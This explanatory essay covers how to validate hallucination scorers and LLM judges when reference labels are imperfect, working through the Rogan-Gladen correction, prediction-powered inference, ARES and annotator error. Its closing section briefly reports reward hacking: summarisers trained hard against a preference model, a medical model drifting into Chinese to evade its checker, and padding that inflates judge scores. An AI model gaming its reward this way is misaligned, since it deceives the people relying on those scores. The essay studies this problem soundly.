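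Vectara supplies the documents, the scorer and the ranking, and it has a commercial interest in all three. It sells access to HHEM and to a tool that corrects hallucinations, and Vectara's *Celebrating 2 Million Downloads of HHEM* promotes the scorer as part of every query its customers make. High hallucination rates for well-known models help sell these products. Vectara has also ranked its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, which came fifth in August 2025 with a rate of 0.9%.

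None of this is evidence that Vectara has favoured anyone, and its researchers published the results in which HHEM did badly. But outsiders can't check the current ranking. Keeping the articles secret helps prevent models from being trained on the test, but it also means that outsiders can run HHEM-2.3, available through Vectara's API, only on their own articles. Vectara could keep most of the articles private and still release a random sample of summaries from each model, with HHEM-2.3's scores, for independent annotators to label.

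## Validating a scorer when the reference labels are imperfect

If independent annotators labelled a sample of Vectara's summaries, anyone could measure how often HHEM-2.3 disagrees with them. That rate would only approximate HHEM-2.3's error rate, because annotators make mistakes too. The same problem affects nearly every accuracy figure for a factual-consistency scorer.

### From actual support to a score

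| Stage | What it is | How error enters |
|---|---|---|
| Actual support | Whether the context establishes everything in the claim | Some claims have no clear answer |
| Annotator's judgement | The reference label | A person overlooks a mistake or applies a different rule |
| Teacher label | A larger model's verdict, used for training | The teacher misjudges some kinds of claim |
| Scorer's output | The trained model's score and verdict | The scorer copies the teacher's mistakes, adds its own, or has a badly placed threshold |

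Scorers trained on rule-made errors or machine-written pairs have no teacher in this sense, but the way their training examples are made can also produce wrong labels.

A test compares the scorer's output with an annotator's judgement because nobody can directly observe whether the context supports a claim. If the scorer and the annotator make the same mistake, it counts as a success. This can happen when the scorer has learned the mistake from its training labels. *ThinknCheck*, for example, was trained on human labels from the same datasets that supply its test data. It can also happen when a claim is hard to judge. If the context says that the Mill Lane library reopened on 4 May and the claim says 4 March, a hurried annotator and a scorer that relies on shared wording may both accept the claim.

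### What wrong labels do to measured accuracy

Suppose a scorer gives the right verdict on a share *A* of claims, and a share *e* of the reference labels are wrong. With only two possible verdicts, the scorer matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, then

measured accuracy = *A*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *A*)*e*

The ClearFacts audit corrected about 7% of labels. If 7% of the reference labels are wrong, a scorer that is right 95% of the time has a measured accuracy of 0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.07 = 88.7%, and a perfect scorer has a measured accuracy of 93%.

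Independent mistakes do little harm to a ranking. They shrink the gap between two scorers by a factor of 1 − 2*e*, or 0.86 here, but the better scorer still comes out ahead on average. Shared mistakes can reverse the order:

| Scorer | Truly right | Wrong together with the label | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes independent of the labels | 95% | 0.35% | 88.7% |
| Reproduces every wrong label | 93% | 7% | 100% |

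Both rows follow from a more general formula. If *s* is the share of claims on which the scorer and the label are both wrong, then

measured accuracy = *A* − *e* + 2*s*

Researchers seldom know *s*, the share of examples that the scorer and the annotators both get wrong. If measured accuracy is 88.7% and 7% of the labels are wrong, true accuracy could be anywhere from 81.7%, if the scorer shares all of the annotators' mistakes, to 95.7%, if it shares none. For a given true accuracy, each half-point increase in *s* raises measured accuracy by one point.

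Label errors distort balanced accuracy even more when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported and that annotators mislabel 7% of each kind. They wrongly mark 66.5 supported claims as unsupported and correctly mark 46.5 of the unsupported ones. A perfect scorer flags only 46.5 of these 113 claims, so it seems to catch 41% of the unsupported claims, and its measured balanced accuracy is about 70%. Real annotators may not err equally in both directions, but when most claims are supported, even a low error rate on them can produce more wrong "unsupported" labels than correct ones.

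### Correcting a reported error rate

People often want to know only how many of a system's claims are unsupported. Counting the claims a scorer flags gives a biased answer, but the bias is predictable if the scorer's error rates are known. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) review it in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*.

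Let *p* be the true share of unsupported claims. The scorer flags some of these correctly and some supported claims by mistake:

reported rate = *p* × catch rate + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, in the form that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses for failure rates:

*p* = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

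Suppose a scorer flags 67% of unsupported claims and 11% of supported ones, roughly the rates for GauntletScore's Reader A on LLM-AggreFact. If 5% of the claims are unsupported, the scorer flags 0.05 × 67% + 0.95 × 11% = 13.8% of all claims. Subtracting the 11% false-positive rate and dividing by the difference between the two rates recovers the true share of unsupported claims: (13.8 − 11) / (67 − 11) = 5%.

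Suppose that in a new field the scorer catches only 50% of inconsistent claims and wrongly flags 20% of consistent ones. If the true rate of inconsistency is still 5%, it flags 21.5% of all claims. The old correction gives (21.5 − 11) / 56 = 18.8%, which is almost four times the true rate and nearly as wrong as the raw figure, though it looks more careful. The scores alone don't reveal the problem, but an impossible corrected rate sometimes does. If the scorer flagged 8% of claims, the old correction would give −5%, which could only result from changed error rates or chance.

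The correction also increases uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues describe a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%. After correction, the estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is large mainly because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. When a condition is rare, most positives may be false alarms, so the false-alarm rate needs a precise estimate.

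A scorer that misses most errors can instead make the error rate look too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies language-model judges of agents that carry out customers' transactions, warns that a near-zero error rate reported by such a judge is weak evidence of the true rate unless people also check some of the output.

### Comparing two systems

Rankings such as Vectara's depend on differences between systems, which a reused correction can seriously distort. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two language models judge whether Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 had answered biology questions correctly. The answer key put Gemma 4.8 percentage points ahead. The table gives Gemma's estimated lead.

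| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one pair of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate rates for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ (explained below), separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models turned a small lead into a large deficit, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The formula divides by Youden's *J*, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 0.56 for the scorer in the example above. Mistral Large's *J* was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell right from wrong in Gemma's answers. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but widened the intervals to about 100 points.

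Fiedler recommends estimating *J* for each system, with a confidence interval, before applying the same correction to them. This check doesn't always prevent errors. On mathematics questions, the two models performed almost equally well and the difference in *J* was compatible with zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind.

These were judgements of exam answers, not of claims against a context, and the biology case was the worst that Fiedler describes in detail. Sharing can also help, as it did when Godbole and Jia used one system's labels to set the threshold for five others. But they could tell that this worked only because they had human labels for all six systems.

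### Prediction-powered inference

A safer approach is to label a small random sample of the very text in question. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses such a sample to measure how far the scorer's average is off, then adjusts the average over all the text:

estimate = scorer's rate on all claims + (human rate − scorer's rate on the labelled sample)

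Suppose the scorer flags 13.8% of the claims in a large collection. In a random sample of 300 claims, it flags 42, or 14%, while people mark 15, or 5%, as unsupported. The estimated share of unsupported claims in the collection is 13.8% + (5% − 14%) = 4.8%. This calculation doesn't require the scorer's catch rate or false-alarm rate. If the scorer behaves differently in a new field, a new sample from that field captures the change.

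The method is unbiased however bad the scorer is, but it isn't always worth using. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the uncertainty of several corrections. The 95% margins below, in percentage points, come from applying these formulas to the same scorer (67% caught, 11% wrongly flagged) with 300 human labels and a very large number of scored claims.

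| Method | 5% of claims unsupported | 50% of claims unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| The 300 human labels alone | ±2.5 | ±5.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±6.5 | ±8.1 |
| PPI | ±3.8 | ±5.2 |
| PPI++ | ±2.3 | ±4.6 |

When only 5% of the claims are unsupported, basic PPI is less precise than using the human labels alone. The scorer and the annotators disagree on about 12% of claims, so the average difference between their verdicts is harder to estimate than the human rate. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the scorer's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. Here the best weight is about 0.22, and thousands of scorer verdicts add only as much precision as about 43 extra human labels. A scorer that caught 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 2% of supported ones would add as much as about 480.

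Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which applies the Rogan-Gladen formula to language-model judges. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

Another reason they prefer Rogan-Gladen is that PPI assumes the labelled sample and the rest of the text come from the same source. Suppose the 300 labels come from an old benchmark in which half of the claims are unsupported, and the scorer's catch and false-alarm rates are the same on both sources. The scorer flags 39% of the benchmark's claims, 11 points too few. PPI would add those 11 points to the 13.8% and report 24.8%, whereas Rogan-Gladen would still give 5%.

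The choice therefore depends on what has changed. Rogan-Gladen still works if the share of errors changes, but not if the scorer gets better or worse at spotting them. Since a new field usually changes both, old labels are a poor basis for either correction. Collecting new labels is feasible. Labeling 300 claims would take one person a little over eight hours at *MiniCheck*'s pace of 100 seconds per claim, or 20 hours at the four minutes per claim that Seo and colleagues needed for the disputed claims in their audit.

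### ARES: synthetic training with a human correction

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) combined PPI with scorers trained on machine-written data. ARES evaluates systems that retrieve a passage and answer a question from it. A language model, FLAN-T5 XXL, writes questions and answers based on passages from the target field. ARES discards a question if searching with it doesn't return its source passage as the top result. For negative examples, it pairs questions with mismatched answers or passages, or has the language model write contradictory answers.

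ARES uses these examples to train three DeBERTa models. The first predicts whether the passage is relevant to the question, the second whether the answer is relevant, and the third whether the answer is faithful to the passage. Only the third is a factual-consistency scorer in the sense used here. ARES then uses a few hundred human labels to correct the models' average predictions.

Most of the tests used mock systems. Saad-Falcon and colleagues mixed right and wrong examples from existing datasets to imitate nine systems with success rates from 70% to 90%, in steps of 2.5 points, and checked whether ARES ranked them correctly. For the cross-domain tests, they trained the judges on one dataset and ranked mock systems built from another. The datasets included Natural Questions (questions about Wikipedia), FEVER (claims to verify), MultiRC (questions about texts from seven domains), and ReCoRD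 (news passages).

| Trained on → tested on | Passage relevance: accuracy | Passage relevance: tau | Answer relevance: accuracy | Answer relevance: tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions → FEVER | 92.4% | 0.89 | 28.4% | 0.89 |
| FEVER → Natural Questions | 85.7% | 1.00 | 22.6% | 0.83 |
| Natural Questions → MultiRC | 81.5% | 0.94 | 92.1% | 0.89 |
| MultiRC → Natural Questions | 87.6% | 1.00 | 80.2% | 0.89 |
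| Natural Questions → ReCoRD | 29.1% | 0.78 | 81.2% | 0.89 |
| ReCoRD → Natural Questions | 80.1% | 0.89 | 92.1% | 0.94 |

ARES still ranked systems well even where a judge was right less than 30% of the time. Saad-Falcon and colleagues credit PPI with compensating for the lost accuracy. PPI can correct the level of the scores, but it is hard to see how it could correct their order, because ARES used one set of 300 labels for all nine systems and the basic formula therefore adds the same number to every system's score.

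A simpler explanation is that a judge can be very inaccurate and still rank systems well. A judge that rejected nearly every output would be about 20% accurate on systems that are right 80% of the time on average. It could still rank those systems correctly if it rejected wrong outputs slightly more often than right ones.

Using one labelled set for several systems also makes the differences between them look smaller. With a *J* of 0.56, a system that is 10 points better than the labelled sample would appear only 5.6 points better. However, Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that in tests with real systems, the intervals contained the true rate more than 95% of the time.

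ARES ranked systems poorly when the changes were larger. Judges trained on Natural Questions had a tau of 0.33 on other languages, 0.28 on computer code and 0.38 on extracting names and other items. A tau of 0.33 means that a judge puts about two-thirds of the pairs of systems in the right order, compared with half for guessing.

None of those results measures faithfulness. For that, Saad-Falcon and colleagues used two sets with human labels from Rashkin and colleagues' work on attribution:

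| Test set | Faithful, by human labels | ARES estimate | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia (dialogue) | 45.8% | 47.8% | 62.5% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 85.9% | 83.5% | 84.0% |

The estimates are within 2.5 points of the human figures, but ARES also used 200 human labels for each set. An estimate from 200 randomly sampled labels alone would typically be off by 2.5 to 3.5 points. On CNN/Daily Mail, accepting every answer would have been 85.9% accurate, slightly better than the trained judge. These results show that combining the judge with human labels works, but they are weak evidence that the synthetic training contributed much.

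A smaller statistical problem is that ARES uses the same human labels to decide when to stop training its judges and to make the correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that intervals come out too narrow when the same data train a model and correct it. Choosing a stopping point is a much milder reuse than full training, so the effect is probably small.

### When the annotators are wrong

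Every correction so far assumes that human judgements are correct. Lee and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and also assume that annotators agree or have already resolved their disagreements. If annotators miss 30% of unsupported claims and make no other mistakes, the 5% they report corresponds to a true rate of about 7%. PPI would then converge on 5%, and more labels from the same annotators would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

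Replacing human labelers with a model makes this problem worse. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 500 GPT-4 labels instead of human ones, ARES's rankings got worse in five of six tests, with tau falling by 0.05 to 0.17, and tau was unchanged in the sixth. With GPT-4 labels as the reference, PPI corrects for the judge's disagreements with GPT-4 but not for the mistakes they share.

In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate how reliable each of several annotators is without any known correct labels. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each annotator's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

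Imperfect labels can still be used to validate a scorer because we can estimate reliable annotators' accuracy from how often they agree. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time and err independently, any two of them agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of claims. We can therefore infer 90% accuracy from 82% agreement. The majority vote is then right 97.2% of the time.

Estimating error rates without a perfect reference usually requires at least three tests. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* covers this problem for medical tests. A single test yields one observed rate but has three unknowns: the true rate, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. Three independent tests yield seven observed frequencies for seven unknowns.

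The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose one claim in ten fools all three annotators, and each is independently right on 90% of the rest. Each annotator is then right on 81% of all claims, but any two agree on 83.8%. The calculation overestimates their accuracy at 91% because shared mistakes raise agreement. Even the majority vote is right only 87.5% of the time. Annotators who follow the same guidelines, or who skim the same long document, could easily share mistakes like these.

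**Independent methods.** Agreement between different scorers has the same limitation, because scorers with different designs can share weaknesses. If two scorers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right on 98.8% of the claims on which they agree. But Godbole and Jia found that both the trained scorers and the GPT models tended to miss errors in copied wording.

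When a judge and the reference labels share a preference, removing it from the judge can make an improvement look like a failure. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a method that removes a judge's preference for longer answers. The method helped on a benchmark whose human labels don't reward length. On Nectar, where the reference rankings come from GPT-4 and reward detail, the share of the two best answers that the judge recovered fell from 0.58 to 0.52. The corrected judge may have got worse, or it may only have stopped sharing GPT-4's preference for detail, and we can't tell which from the reference rankings.

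The same thing happened on a set of summaries with human scores, where recovery fell from 0.52 to 0.43 over 20 articles. Longer summaries may really have been better in that set. The human scores make that explanation more plausible but don't prove it.

Tests with known answers avoid annotators' mistakes. For example, a tester who changes "4 May" to "4 March" knows that the context no longer supports the claim. But these tests bring back error shift, because the tester chooses which errors to include. The catch rate in the Rogan-Gladen formula depends on the mix of errors in the real text, so these tests can't supply it.

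The remedies fail in different circumstances, so combining them makes sense. Mistakes that annotators and scorers share matter most, and the most direct way to look for them is to have experts carefully recheck a random sample that includes claims on which everyone agreed. The ClearFacts audit rechecked only labels that at least one model disputed, so it couldn't measure these shared mistakes.

### Training a generator on the score

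Validation is harder when a scorer's scores affect the text it later evaluates. Suppose the scorer above filters a system's output. Of 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported, it removes about 34 of the unsupported claims and 105 of the supported ones. The share of unsupported claims falls from 5% to 1.9%, but the scorer flags none of the remaining claims, so the uncorrected estimate is 0%. The Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates gives (0 − 11) / 56 = −20%, because it still subtracts 11 points for false alarms that no longer occur.

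Training a generator has a similar effect to filtering, but less directly. The generator learns to avoid the errors that the scorer detects, but isn't penalized for the others.

Goyal and Durrett found that human judges also noticed the benefit. They ran their word-link scorer on the summaries used to train an XSum summariser, and training then skipped the words the scorer marked as unsupported. They compared this method with ordinary training and with loss truncation, an existing method for learning from noisy data. Seven crowd workers judged each summary for a set of 50 articles, and the last column gives the average share who called a summary factual.

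| Training method | Words flagged by the scorer | Sentences flagged by the scorer | Judged factual by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2% | 74.0% | 37.4% |
| Loss truncation | 31.1% | 70.9% | 39.1% |
| Ignoring flagged words | 23.7% | 61.4% | 46.5% |

The first two columns are weak evidence because the same scorer cleaned the training data and scored the result. The human ratings are independent of the scorer and rose by 9.1 points, though 50 articles is a small sample. The scorer only removed words from the training summaries and never rewarded the summariser for a high score, which limited the risk that the summariser would learn to produce text the scorer wrongly accepts.

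When a learned score is the reward, further training can reverse the initial gains. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained summarizers against a model that predicted which summaries people prefer. Moderate training produced summaries that people liked better. With heavier training, the predicted preference kept rising while people's actual preference fell. The model scored general quality, not factual consistency, but the same problem could arise with any imperfect scorer.

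For factual-consistency scorers, the closest evidence lacks human ratings. During training, the medical model drifted into Chinese, where its English-language checker was less likely to find contradictions. Ramprasad and Wallace raised scores by inserting, by hand, stock phrases that add no facts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) similarly padded answers with repeated list items, and some language-model judges preferred the padded versions. These cases show that a score can rise when the text hasn't improved, but they don't show how often ordinary training leads a generator to exploit this.

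A second scorer from another model family can catch some of this exploitation, unless it has the same weaknesses as the first. After the generator is trained, the human labels used earlier to calibrate the scorer no longer show how it behaves on the generator's output, so a correction such as PPI needs human labels on a new random sample of that output.
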